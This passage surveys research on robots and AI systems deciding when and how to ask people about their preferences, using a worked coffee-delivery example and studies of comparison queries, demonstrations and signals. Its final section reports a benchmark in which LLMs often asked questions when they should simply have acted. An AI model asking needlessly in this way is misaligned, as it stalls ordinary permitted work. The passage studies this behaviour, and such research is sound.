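Jiang and colleagues also tested whether help made a difference by replaying each of 40 situations from the simulator with and without the operator's help. With help, the robot explored 7.7 m² more in the same period (95% confidence interval 6.5 to 9.0). This comparison directly measures the value of a request, and it is possible because a simulator can run the same moment twice.

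A robot that is unsure of someone's values has no such count. It never observes her reward, so it can't learn from experience which questions improved the delivery. It could train on a substitute, such as how often people correct it when it has asked a question and when it hasn't. But whether she corrects the robot also depends on whether she is watching it, and she may well watch more closely just after it has asked her something.

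## Choose what to ask and in which form

So far, the coffee robot has only had to decide when to ask one question, "Do you mind if I pass your laptop?" It could also show the woman both routes on a screen, ask her to carry the cup once herself, or roll slowly towards the laptop and watch what she does.

In principle, the value of information can rank all of these queries, and with two routes the calculation takes a few lines of arithmetic. But a robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, and calculating the value of information would mean planning its movements again for every possible reply to every query. Many researchers therefore rank queries by *information gain*, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the robot's belief and requires no planning.

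### Questions a person can answer

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, studied robots that learn from comparisons. The robot shows a person two *trajectories*, which are complete movements from start to finish, and she picks the one she prefers. Her reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of its *features*, measurable properties such as its speed or its distance from the laptop, and θ is the list of weights. If Q is the pair of trajectories and q is her choice, then

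information gain of Q = H(q | Q) − average over θ of H(q | θ, Q)

where H is entropy. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which trajectory she will pick. The other term is how uncertain she would be herself, averaged over the robot's belief about her weights. A good query is therefore one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person finds easy.

Suppose the robot shows the two routes on the screen, with the same figures as before. A person who minds taps the long route with probability 0.97, and a person who doesn't mind taps the short one with probability 0.71. If the robot's belief that she minds is 0.3, it expects each tap about half the time, so its uncertainty about her answer is about 1 bit. The person's uncertainty averages 0.3 × 0.19 + 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.67 bits, so the robot gains 0.33 bits from the query. If it showed her the same route twice, both uncertainties would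 be 1 bit and it would gain nothing.

An older method, *volume removal*, chooses each query to rule out as many possible weights as it can. With two options, a query's score depends only on how evenly the robot expects the answers to split. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing the same trajectory twice gets the best possible score. For the coffee robot, this pointless query scores 0.50000, while the two real routes score 0.49998. The researchers argue that the method had worked in practice only because its search usually stops at another query before finding the pointless one. Even then, it tends to choose pairs that are hard to tell apart, such as reaching for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

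Fifteen people tried both methods in two simulations, and 12 people tried them with a real Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three settings. In the simulations, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Easy questions seem to help the robot as well as the person, because people make fewer mistakes when answering them.

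Bıyık and colleagues also let a person who can't decide answer "About Equal", which she is more likely to choose when the two trajectories are close in value. If I add this option to the coffee robot's screen, with their setting for how big a difference people notice, 40% of people who don't mind would tap it, but only 6% of those who do mind. Tapping it would lower the robot's belief that she minds from 0.3 to 0.06, so the robot would take the short route.

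### When to stop asking

Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each query's information gain, and the robot stops asking when even the best query has a negative score. The penalty can represent the person's time or how hard a query is to interpret. In one set of simulations, the penalty was smaller if the two trajectories differed mainly in one feature.

Their proof that this stopping rule is optimal covers only plans with a fixed number of further questions. A robot that can decide after each answer whether to continue may do better. Suppose its belief in "minds" is 0.05, answers are right 90% of the time, and each question carries a penalty of 0.12 bits. One question gains 0.115 bits, so the robot would stop under this rule. But there is a 14% chance of hearing "I mind", which would raise the belief to 0.32. A follow-up question would then gain 0.47 bits, if errors in the two answers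 were independent. Asking once, and following up only after "I mind", gains about 0.04 bits on average after subtracting the penalties.

It is also hard to tell from a question's information gain how much it will improve the delivery. At a belief of 0.3, the spoken question gains 0.46 bits and improves the delivery by 2.04 points, but at 0.72, after a glance, it gains 0.44 bits and doesn't improve the delivery. Information gain is more useful when a robot is learning about someone for many future tasks and can't yet tell which of her preferences will matter.

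### Indifferent or just busy?

A robot that learns from comparisons has to start with some belief about a person's values. *DemPref*, a method in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020), gets this belief from demonstrations and then refines it with comparisons. But a person may not attend to everything she cares about while demonstrating a task.

*Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes almost the same situation as ours. A person guides a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or was just busy with the cup.

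They represent this by giving each feature its own rationality parameter β in the Boltzmann model. The probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ(τ))

where φᵢ(τ) is the total of feature i along the trajectory, θᵢ is how much she cares about it, and βᵢ is how closely she attends to it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects what she does. If she cares a lot about the laptop but isn't attending to it, θᵢ might be 5 and βᵢ zero. If she is attending but doesn't care, θᵢ is zero and βᵢ might be 1. Both products are zero, so both people give the same demonstrations, and collecting more of them won't help. The robot has to change βᵢ by drawing her attention to the laptop.

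Their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, does this as follows:

1. The robot calculates how much each feature varies across the person's demonstrations. If the cup's tilt hardly changes but its distance from the laptop changes a lot, she was probably controlling only the tilt.
2. It compares each variance with those of simulated people who either attended to that feature or ignored it. This is necessary because a variation that is normal for one feature may be large for another.
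3. For every possible set of features, it calculates the probability that she neglected exactly those, and picks the most probable set. Four features have 16 possible sets and eight have 256, so an LLM first removes irrelevant features, such as the distance to an apple.
4. It tells her, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations that focus on this.
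5. It learns from both groups of demonstrations. The neglected features get a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and the other features get the reverse.

In simulation, a person gave ten demonstrations that ignored one of four features, followed by up to five new ones. The robot learned faster than robots that asked about features at random, and did nearly as well as one that was told which feature the person had ignored. There was little to gain when the person had ignored the cup's height above the table, because the original demonstrations happened to keep the cup low. The advantage also held when the person ignored two features, though its size varied.

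### Three ways to ask for another demonstration

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real Franka arm by hand. The robot asked for new demonstrations in three ways, and every participant tried all of them. The change in reward is a fraction of the range between the worst and best test trajectories, so 0.021 is about 2%.

| Before asking, the robot | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Preferred by |
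|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 people |
| Shows the movement it has learned | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 people |
| Names the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 people |

Naming the feature gave significantly better rewards than either alternative, but the differences in workload and preference were not significant. Some participants liked seeing a movement they could repair, but after watching it they often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong.

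The gain depended on the separate β values in step 5. When Merker and colleagues trained on the same demonstrations without them, naming the feature gave a change of −0.017, no better than the alternatives. When they applied the separate values to all three groups, the differences between the groups were no longer significant. The study therefore doesn't show that people gave much better demonstrations once they knew what the robot was unsure about. Naming the feature still matters because it gives the robot a reason to assume that the person was attending to that feature.

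The sentence was also ambiguous. When people were told that the robot was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some demonstrated a safe working distance and came closer than before, while others stayed as far away as they could.

The study also leaves out the case that motivated the method, because the researchers told participants that all four features mattered. Nobody was indifferent to any of them, and the robot always named the right one. Merker and colleagues suggest that a robot could first ask whether a feature matters at all. That seems the obvious first question for the coffee robot, since the woman wouldn't have to demonstrate anything if she said no.

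### Ask her to choose instead

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) argue in *Asking Smarter Questions* that asking for another demonstration puts the burden back on somebody who has already struggled to show what she wants. In this follow-up, the robot uses the same diagnosis to choose comparisons for her to judge.

A standard robot takes its initial belief about the person's values from her demonstrations. If she neglected the laptop in them, the robot may be confident that she hardly cares about it, and must use its early queries to correct this mistake. Merker and colleagues correct the belief before the queries begin. They keep it for features that she demonstrated well, make it flat for those she neglected, and concentrate it near zero for irrelevant ones. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the information-gain formula picks pairs of trajectories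 that differ in those.

In simulations of a robot arm carrying coffee or a kitchen utensil, the corrected belief gave 13.0% more reward than the standard one after five comparisons, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four comparisons. But if the robot mistakenly flags a feature that the person demonstrated well, it throws away good information and has to learn it again.

The robot can also tell her which feature to focus on when comparing trajectories. It then assumes that her choice depends only on that feature. This helped at first, but when she had neglected only one feature, the reward declined as she answered more questions. The robot was learning about the neglected feature without learning how she would trade it off against the others.

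Such an instruction could mislead the coffee robot. Suppose the woman doesn't mind the short route because it brings her coffee sooner. If the robot asks her to think only about the distance to her laptop, she may tap the long route, since she gains nothing from having the cup nearer her keyboard. If the robot treats this as her overall preference, it would raise its belief that she minds the short route, when it should lower that belief.

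A study with twelve people tested the two ideas separately and together. The robot started from either the standard or the corrected belief, and either did or didn't name the feature to focus on. Each participant tried all four combinations, answering ten comparisons on a screen for each of two tasks. Starting from the corrected belief and naming the feature each significantly improved the learned reward, by similar amounts, and doing both worked best.

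Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and their purpose easier to understand. Workload fell from about 25 to 17 on the 100-point scale. Participants didn't feel that the questions covered the important parts of the task any better, and they didn't significantly prefer having explanations. One participant liked balancing the features on their own instead of focusing on one.

These results are stronger than those of the earlier study, but the robot had some help because it always had the correct diagnosis and a simulated person had provided the flawed demonstrations. Participants were again given four goals to follow, so the study measured how well the robot learned the researchers' preferences rather than the participants' own.

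Merker and colleagues also compared workload across the two studies. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for comparisons and 31.7 for guiding the arm by hand. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for guiding, but this difference was not significant. It nearly disappeared when they left out physical demand, so comparisons seem to reduce physical effort more than mental effort.

### Demonstrate, compare, correct or approve

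A robot can also choose the form of feedback as it goes along. *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that chooses among demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and yes-or-no judgments of a single trajectory.

Like Jeon and colleagues' method, the algorithm treats every reply as a choice in which the person accepts some trajectories and rejects others. The robot can therefore calculate the information gain from the best query of each form and compare the gains.

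In three of the four simulated tasks, the robot asked for one demonstration and then almost entirely for comparisons. In the fourth, which didn't allow demonstrations, it asked for 14 to 18 corrections before switching to comparisons. This supports the order that DemPref uses, which *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) justifies on the grounds that demonstrations convey the general idea of what someone wants, while comparisons settle the details. But DemPref always asked for three demonstrations, and when the robot has to ask from the same starting position every time, the later ones mostly repeat the first.

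Fitzgerald and colleagues also tried to account for the person's effort. They set the cost of a demonstration at 20, a correction at 15, a comparison at 10 and a yes-or-no question at 5, and the robot asked more yes-or-no questions as a result. But they divided the information gain by the logarithm of the cost. A demonstration has four times the cost of a yes-or-no question, yet the robot would choose it for just over 1.9 times the information. Multiplying every cost by ten reduces this ratio to 1.4, although the person's effort hasn't changed. With the coffee robot's cost of 1, the formula would divide by zero. Subtracting the cost, as in the value of information, avoids these problems if the cost and the gain are in the same unit.

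The simulated people in these tests always gave the best available response. Real people make mistakes, and the effect of a mistake depends on the form of feedback. A slightly clumsy demonstration is still roughly right, whereas a mistaken "yes" means the opposite of what the person intended. Fitzgerald and colleagues used the same β for every form and suggest that future work use a separate value for each.

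Some forms also suit particular gaps in the robot's knowledge. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that language is better for saying which features matter, and demonstrations are better for showing how to trade them off. With the coffee robot, for example, "Mind the laptop" names a feature in three words, but the robot still wouldn't know how long a detour she would accept.

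When a person pushes the robot's arm away from the laptop, she also changes the arm's height, speed and distance from everything else on the desk. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) avoids this by letting her rearrange the scene while the robot's motion stays the same. If she slides the laptop away from the robot's path, the robot can attribute her reaction only to the laptop. She can also show how she wants objects placed relative to each other, which she can't do by moving the robot.

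All these methods can only choose between possibilities the robot already represents. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), 500 simulated people taught a robot arm with one demonstration and ten comparisons. DemPref did worse than the paper's own method when DemPref's list of features was missing one of the three that mattered. If the coffee robot has no feature for the laptop, its formula will never select a question about the laptop.

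### Move and watch for a reaction

A robot can also ask without words. In *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) programmed a self-driving car to find out whether a nearby driver was paying attention. The car edges into her lane or a junction, or brakes gently in front of her, and checks whether she responds as an attentive driver would.

To plan this, the car needs a model of how each type of driver would react. Sadigh and colleagues learned a reward function from people's driving in a simulator, then reduced the weight on avoiding collisions to represent a distracted driver. For each manoeuvre, the car predicts what each type of driver would do, assuming that she knows the car's next moves and responds in her own best interest. It picks the manoeuvre with the highest

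expected fall in entropy + λ × task reward

where λ sets how much the task matters compared with the information. The task reward includes a penalty for collisions, so that the car keeps driving safely while it tests her.

In simulation, a car that probed identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only watched in all three situations. The watching car sometimes mistook distracted drivers for attentive ones and vice versa. Sadigh and colleagues report that probing was also significantly more accurate in a study with real people, where they distracted some drivers with phones.

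Sadigh and colleagues added the bonus for information because they couldn't solve the full POMDP for continuous movement. The bonus can make the car test a driver for no good reason, for example just before it turns off the road. They also say that more work is needed on how people feel about being tested, which seems especially important if a robot tests people by moving a full cup of coffee towards their laptops.

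### One delivery, priced in points

For a single delivery, we can compare all of these using the same points as for the coffee. The robot's belief is 0.3. A spoken question and a choice on the screen each subtract 1 point, and a slow start on the short route subtracts 0.5 for the delay. A person who minds reacts to the slow start 80% of the time, and the robot then goes round. A person who doesn't mind never reacts.

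The robot can also set off at normal speed and rely on the woman to stop it. If she does, the delivery scores only 3 points, because she has had to intervene and the robot has to turn back. If she minds but doesn't stop it in time, the delivery scores −10 as usual.

| What the robot does | Expected points | Chance of passing the laptop of someone who minds |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the long route without asking | 6.00 | 0 |
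| Watches for a glance | 6.60 | 12% |
| Shows both routes on the screen | 6.84 | 1% |
| Asks, with answers right 90% of the time | 7.04 | 3% |
| Sets off, and she stops it 80% of the time | 7.12 | 6% |
| Starts slowly | 7.34 | 6% |
| Asks, with answers always right | 7.80 | 0 |
| Sets off, and she always stops it in time | 7.90 | 0 |

Setting off and waiting for a correction ranks first or fourth, depending on how reliably she steps in. It beats a perfect answer only if she stops the robot in time in more than 97% of the cases where she minds, and it beats one that is 90% reliable if she does so in more than 78% of them. Even 78% may be optimistic, since Wang and colleagues found that many people wait until a robot has nearly finished before they correct it.

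The slow start has a similar weakness. Suppose 20% of people who don't mind also look up and frown because a robot is moving slowly beside their desk. The robot then goes round unnecessarily on 14% of its trips and loses 4 points each time, which lowers the average to 6.78. A spoken question now does better, because "I mind" is easier to interpret than a frown.

The ranking also depends on how bad a mistake is. If passing the laptop of someone who minds scored −20 instead of −10, the slow start and the 90% answer would tie at 6.74 points. If it scored below −20, the robot should ask the question rather than start slowly, because asking leads to half as many of these mistakes.

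The choice on the screen does worse than the spoken question because 29% of people who don't mind tap the long route anyway. If she can easily put a preference into words, the robot may as well ask her directly. Comparisons are more useful for preferences she can judge when she sees them but couldn't state as numbers, such as how fast the cup should move or how much it may tilt.

The table leaves out demonstrations because one is hardly ever worth the effort for a single delivery. Even perfect information is worth only 2.8 points here, so the robot shouldn't ask her to get up and carry the cup if doing so loses her 3 points. Over twenty deliveries she would easily gain those points back, but a spoken answer would make up for its effort sooner. A demonstration is worth the extra effort only if it also teaches the robot things she wouldn't have thought to mention, such as how high to hold the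 cup and which side of the desk to put it on.

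## Show the person what the robot has learned

So far, the coffee robot has not shown the woman what it believes. It could show her what it is about to do, for example by projecting an arrow onto the floor along its planned route. If she doesn't like the route, she can say so; otherwise, she can carry on working.

As with a spoken announcement, the robot learns about θ only from how she reacts to the arrow. Her reaction depends on what she now thinks the robot will do, so the model has to include her belief about the robot to work out how useful the arrow is.

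### What her silence means

Suppose she speaks up with probability 0.6 if she expects the robot to take the wrong route for her, and otherwise says nothing. When the robot's belief that she minds is 0.3, it plans to take the long route. If she knows this, she has a reason to speak only if she doesn't mind. Silence then has probability 1 if she minds and 0.4 if she doesn't, so it raises the robot's belief to 0.52.

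If she instead expects the short route, silence lowers the belief to 0.15, so the robot should go past the laptop. If she is equally likely to expect either route, silence has probability 0.7 whichever preference she has, so the robot learns nothing from it.

The hidden part of the state therefore needs two entries, θ and the route she expects, and the arrow changes only the second.

Suppose the effort of speaking up subtracts 0.5 points and the distraction of the arrow subtracts 0.2. If she always notices the arrow, showing it yields 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (0.6 × 9.5 + 0.4 × 6) − 0.2 = 7.27 points. Without the arrow, she is equally likely to expect either route, so people who don't mind speaking up do so only half as often.

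| What the robot does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Plans the long route, shows nothing | 6.69 |
| Asks, with answers right 90% of the time | 7.04 |
| Plans the long route, shows the arrow | 7.27 |
| Asks, with answers always right | 7.80 |

The arrow can also make the question unnecessary. If she sees the arrow and says nothing, an answer that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.91 points, which is less than the 1 point the robot loses by asking.

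### What the robot has to assume about her

To track the person's belief, the robot has to make assumptions about what she expected at first, whether she saw the signal, what she took it to mean, and how she thinks the robot will react to her reply. This reasoning can continue indefinitely, since she may also wonder what the robot thinks she expects, and most models stop after one or two levels.

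Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, make a strong assumption to keep this manageable. Their robot represents the user's view of it with a second copy of its own planning model that differs only in its probabilities. This assumes the user knows every goal the robot might have and how it plans, but not which goal it has now. The robot says whatever most raises the probability of its real plan in this copy. For the coffee robot, "I'm going down the corridor" gives the user no information about the route because both routes start there. "I'm turning left at the fork" gives her 1 bit if she thought the routes equally likely.

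In an on-screen test, ten people guessed the goal of a warehouse robot as it described its plan one step at a time. When the robot began with the most informative steps, such as "I will grab a red circle", they were right 85% of the time after about two steps. They needed nearly all of the steps to do as well when it described its plan from the beginning.

These participants had a thorough introduction to the robot, which most people don't get. *Teaching is a Process* (2026) cites work suggesting that the mismatch between how people mean to teach and how robots learn is systematic. If it is, a designer can't account for it just by lowering β, because that only makes the modelled person more random.

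### Pointing at the expected answer

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, studied a robot that signals while a person teaches it to sort objects into bins. Each time she picks up an object:

1. The robot calculates how likely she is to choose each bin, averaging the Boltzmann formula over its belief about θ.
2. It moves or looks towards the most likely bin. Its speed is its top speed multiplied by that bin's probability, so a robot that is 60% sure turns at 60% of its top speed.
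3. She puts the object in the right bin, and the robot updates its belief.

The robot does this every time, so it never has to decide whether a signal is worthwhile. It also shows what it expects her to do, which isn't always what it would do itself. If the coffee robot used this method and assumed that she always picks the better route, it would turn towards the short route at 70% of its top speed, then take the long one because a mistake would be so bad. In the sorting task all mistakes are equally bad, so the robot would do what it expects her to do.

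To see why the feedback might help, Huang and colleagues simulated an ideal teacher who doesn't know the robot's initial belief or which features it can represent. She considers several robots she might be teaching. After each signal, she gives more weight to those that would have given the same signal, and works out what each would learn from her example. She then picks the next example that should improve the robot most. Feedback led her to better examples only when the robot started with a misleading belief. In most cases, though, it improved her estimate of what the robot knew, even when the robot couldn't learn the task.

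Eighty-seven people then taught robots on a screen. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects on an outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Each person taught one robot without feedback and then one with feedback.

| The robot | Accuracy with feedback | Teacher's estimate of what it knew |
|---|---|---|
| Has no initial bias | No different | Better for both rules |
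| Starts out favouring the nearest bin | Higher | No significant change |
| Can't represent shape | Lower | Better for the shape rule |

Feedback led people to use more of their examples on the outer ring when the robot was biased or couldn't represent shape. This helped the biased robot, but the robot that couldn't represent shape had no way to use those examples, and people gave it more of them before they realised this. Since the round with feedback always came last, practice may explain some of the gain. But practice should also have helped people teach the unbiased robot, unless that robot was already doing about as well as it could.

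People didn't teach any better when the speed varied than when it was fixed, and the fixed speed made it easier for them to know when to stop.

### Questions that mislead

People also learn about a robot from its questions. If the coffee robot shows the woman two movements and one of them tips the cup over, she may conclude that the robot hasn't learned that coffee can spill.

Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, give the example of a robot that puts away dishes. It has learned to stack them but not how high to carry them. Its most informative question asks the person to choose between a movement that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and therefore doesn't stack them. The robot learns a lot about height from the answer, but the question makes the person think that it hasn't learned to stack.

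Their robot scores each question Q by

information gain of Q + λ × b_H(z\*)

z\* summarises what the robot has learned, as the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the movements it might now choose. b_H(z\*) is the probability the person assigns to this summary after seeing the question, and λ sets the weight of that probability. In the model, the person expects questions to resemble what the robot has learned, so the likelihood of a question is proportional to exp(−d²), where d is the distance between z\* and the same summary calculated for the movements in the question.

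Suppose the robot is certain that the distance from the stack should be 0, and its estimate of the right height has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If the misleading question shows heights of 0.1 and 0.9, and stacking distances of 0 and 1, then d² is 0.51 and exp(−d²) is 0.60. For a question in which both movements stack the dishes, at heights of 0.1 and 0.7, exp(−d²) is 0.99. This question is still about height, but it no longer suggests that the robot is unsure about stacking.

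Habibian and colleagues say that the most revealing question would show two movements that both stack the dishes and go up and down, with the same average height. The answer would tell the robot nothing. But if the height feature is the average height, this question has no spread in height, so by their formula it suggests that the robot is certain. Two movements with heights of 0.2 and 0.8 would match z\* exactly and also get a useful answer. Revealing what the robot has learned and getting a useful answer conflict more as the robot learns, because the standard deviation shrinks and a revealing question then shows two almost identical movements.

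Information gain shrinks as the robot learns, while the second term, which measures how well a question shows the person what the robot has learned, doesn't. Habibian and colleagues prove that, if people answer consistently, the robot ends up choosing questions only for what they show the person. Since the score includes no penalty for asking, the robot never stops by itself, so the person has to decide when it has learned enough.

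In an online survey, 50 people correctly identified what a robot was unsure about when shown three revealing questions at a time. Habibian and colleagues then compared the combined score with information gain alone on a real Fetch robot. Ten people rated the learned behaviour about equally under both, but found the questions chosen with the combined score easier to answer and more revealing.

Ten other people taught the robot to stack dishes until they thought it was ready, up to a limit of 12 questions. The robot typically knew enough after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, people never felt confident, so they answered all 12. With the combined score, they stopped after about six. If each question loses 1 point, as in the coffee example, stopping earlier saves about 6 points.

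After each answer, a robot could instead play back the movement it has learned. This study didn't test that as an alternative. In the earlier study of neglected features, people who watched such a movement often misjudged which feature was wrong, which is some reason for caution.

### A commander and three scouts

Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment*, had robots learn a person's values and explain themselves at the same time. In their computer game, a human commander sends three robot scouts across an unknown map of 20 × 20 tiles. The scouts' four goals are to save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore tiles and collect resources. Each goal has a percentage showing how much it matters, and the four percentages add up to 100. Only the commander knows these percentages, so the scouts start by assuming 25% for each goal.

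In each round, every scout proposes a path, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts learn from this in two steps:

- They assume that the commander is more likely to accept a path if the team does better with it than without it, and shift their weights to make the commander's actual decisions more probable. Suppose a detour gains one unit of resources and loses one of time. At equal weights, the scouts expect the commander to accept it half the time. If she rejects it, a step size of 0.1 changes the weights to 20% for resources and 30% for time.
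- They also assume that she is teaching them, as pedagogic people do. Three proposals allow eight combinations of "accept" and "reject", and she is more likely to pick one that would move the scouts' weights towards hers. The scouts therefore compare her reply with the seven she could have given, and shift their weights a little further.

Each scout proposes what it currently thinks best rather than what would be most informative. Yuan and colleagues argue that the most informative proposals tend to be the ones the scouts are least sure about, so choosing them would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they had learned. If all three proposals ignore suspicious devices, a commander who cares about devices can see the mistake and correct it.

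The researchers compared three groups of 45 students. One group saw only the proposed paths. Another also saw a short reason, such as that a path was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The last group saw the short reason plus details of what the path would sacrifice and how the scouts' weights had changed.

They measured how well the scouts ranked the four goals with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. If no goals tie, the share of pairs in the right order is (1 + τ)/2.

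| Commander sees | τ at the end | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% |
| Short reasons | 0.4 | 70% |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% |

Guessing would get half of the pairs right, so the scouts learned little from people who saw no reasons. Both kinds of explanation led to significantly better results, with no significant difference between them. All three groups worked with the same learning algorithm, so the gain came from better feedback. For the same reason, the experiment can't show how much the assumption about teaching contributed. The analysis left out 13 people with outlying alignment scores, which may have made the groups look more consistent than they were.

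Participants also regularly estimated the scouts' current weights. Those who saw only proposals didn't get better at this during the game. Those who saw full explanations made the most accurate estimates, but their scouts didn't learn noticeably better. This may be because a commander with only eight possible replies can pick a good one without understanding the scouts in detail.

Trust didn't differ between the groups. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) concludes that showing people what a robot has learned can increase their trust and improve their teaching. In this game, though, the scouts always reached their destination, so people in every group had little reason to distrust them.

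### People steer differently when they can see the belief

In *shared autonomy*, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot infers what she is reaching for and adds its own movement. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) tested a screen that shows how likely the robot thinks each object is to be the person's target. With this display, people were more likely to let go of the controls in an online study with 25 participants, and gave significantly fewer joystick inputs in a study with 10 people and a real arm.

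A robot that shows its belief therefore needs a different response model. The original model is the Boltzmann formula with a cost in place of the reward. For a joystick input a and a goal θ, the cost is

change in distance to θ + ‖a‖

where ‖a‖ is the size of the input. The effort term is the same for every goal, so it cancels out when the robot compares them. Hoegerman and colleagues changed the cost to

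change in distance to θ + b(θ) × ‖a‖

where b(θ) is the probability the robot displays for that goal. A person who sees that the robot is already right has less reason to make an effort, so continued steering counts against the goals the robot displays as likely.

Suppose a fork and a spoon lie side by side, and the robot displays 0.7 for the fork and 0.3 for the spoon. A person then pushes the joystick towards both. With ‖a‖ and β equal to 1, the old formula leaves the fork at 0.7. The new one lowers it to 0.61, because a person who wanted the fork would probably have let the robot continue without pushing the joystick.

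If she lets go, the cost is zero for every goal under both formulas, so the robot's belief stays the same. The robot responds by taking more control of the arm.

Twelve people then tried the new version on three kitchen tasks. They gave significantly fewer inputs with it, and rated it above both the robot with no display and the one that showed its belief but learned in the old way. The new version also had its own rule for how quickly the robot takes control, so the study doesn't show how much the new learning formula contributed. But the study does support changing how the robot learns when a display changes what people do.

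### Missed and misread signals

Signals take attention, and people can miss or misread them. People in the table-carrying study, for example, doubted the robot that said it knew the best way. Huang and colleagues tested how well people understand a less explicit signal by repeating their sorting task with a real PR2 robot, which looked at the bin it expected. They didn't tell the 17 participants what the robot's gaze meant.

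Nine people worked out what the robot's gaze meant. The others thought that the robot was looking at where the object had come from, or nodding. The feedback improved teaching only for those nine. Almost nobody noticed that the robot turned its head at different speeds. Yet even people who misunderstood the gaze found it easier to tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching, so a signal can make people feel better informed even when they misunderstand it.

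If nine out of 17 people understood the coffee robot's arrow and the others ignored it, showing it would yield 6.90 points. That is better than showing nothing, but worse than asking a question that gets the right answer 90% of the time. About 71% of people would need to understand the arrow for it to beat that question, so the robot might do better if it also said "I'm going this way".

Longer explanations aren't necessarily better. In the scout game, a round took about 81 seconds with proposals alone, 82 with short reasons and 120 with full explanations. The short reasons gave most of the benefit to the scouts' learning. Full explanations made the game about ten minutes longer than short reasons did, with no significant further gain in learning.

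Misreading a signal can also do more damage than missing it. Suppose the woman minds coffee being carried past her laptop, sees the arrow along the long route, and says "fine" to approve it. The robot takes this as permission for the short route and carries the coffee past her laptop. If more than about 5% of people who mind reply like this, the robot should ask instead of showing the arrow, and above 12%, even showing nothing would be better than showing the arrow. The designer can avoid most of this risk by having the robot change its route only when she names the other route.

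## Test the model and find its faults

Every number in the coffee robot's model is a guess, including the 1 point for an interruption and the probability that an answer is right. To find out whether a robot built on these guesses asks well, a designer has to compare it with robots that move the same way but ask differently.

The test should compare the robot with four others. One never asks, to show what questions add, and another always asks, to show whether asking selectively helps. A third asks as often as the robot under test, but at random. The fourth knows θ from the start, so its score is the best that asking could achieve.

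The test also has to include situations in which asking is a mistake. Suppose the robot's belief is 0.3, answers are always right, and half the cups have a lid. An answer is then worth only 0.6 points, which is less than the robot loses by asking.

| Robot | Cup with a lid | Cup without a lid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 8.2 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Asks on a random half of deliveries | 8.0 | 6.9 | 7.45 |
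| Always asks | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Asks when the answer is worth more than 1 point | 8.2 | 7.8 | 8.0 |
| Knows θ already | 8.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |

If no cup had a lid, the robot that always asks would tie with the one that calculates what an answer is worth. The random robot asks as many questions as the calculating one, so the 0.55-point difference between their scores comes entirely from asking on the right deliveries.

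Designers should report task reward and the number of questions separately, because readers may disagree about how heavily to penalise a question. If nobody can score the outcomes, the share of preferences satisfied is a reasonable substitute for task reward. Designers should also report results separately for people who mind the robot passing their laptop. When answers are right 90% of the time, the robot passes the laptop of someone who minds on only 3% of deliveries, but this affects one in ten of the people who mind.

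The number of questions is a poor measure of burden by itself. The operators of the exploring robot reported the heaviest workload when it never alerted them, so a test should measure the effort of the whole task, including watching the robot.

### Cases that call for opposite choices

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests LLMs with matched pairs of cases. In most pairs, both cases lack the same kind of information, but it matters in only one of them. For example, a model helping a group choose an apartment doesn't know which of two apartments one member prefers. If the same apartment is the best choice for the group either way, the model should pick it. Otherwise, it should ask. In the remaining pairs, one of the two requests is impossible to meet, and the model should propose the least disruptive permitted change to the requirements.

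GPT-6 Astra chose correctly in 92.6% of 4,320 cases, and got both cases right in 85.6% of pairs. Both GPT-6 Astra and Claude-5-Sonnet were good at detecting when they should ask, but much worse at detecting when they should simply act. Half of the cases called for acting, and GPT-6 Astra got 14% of those wrong, compared with fewer than 1% of the others. Cases that called for acting accounted for 303 of its 321 errors and 468 of Claude-5-Sonnet's 551.

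Some of these errors come from the wording of the test. On a separate set of 540 pairs, Astra got both cases right 76.7% of the time with the original instructions and 98.3% when the instructions specified the required form of the answer. Unclear instructions also affected the automatic checks. Astra recognised all 720 impossible requests, but none of its responses passed the full check, because they left an action out of a field that the original instructions hadn't clearly described.

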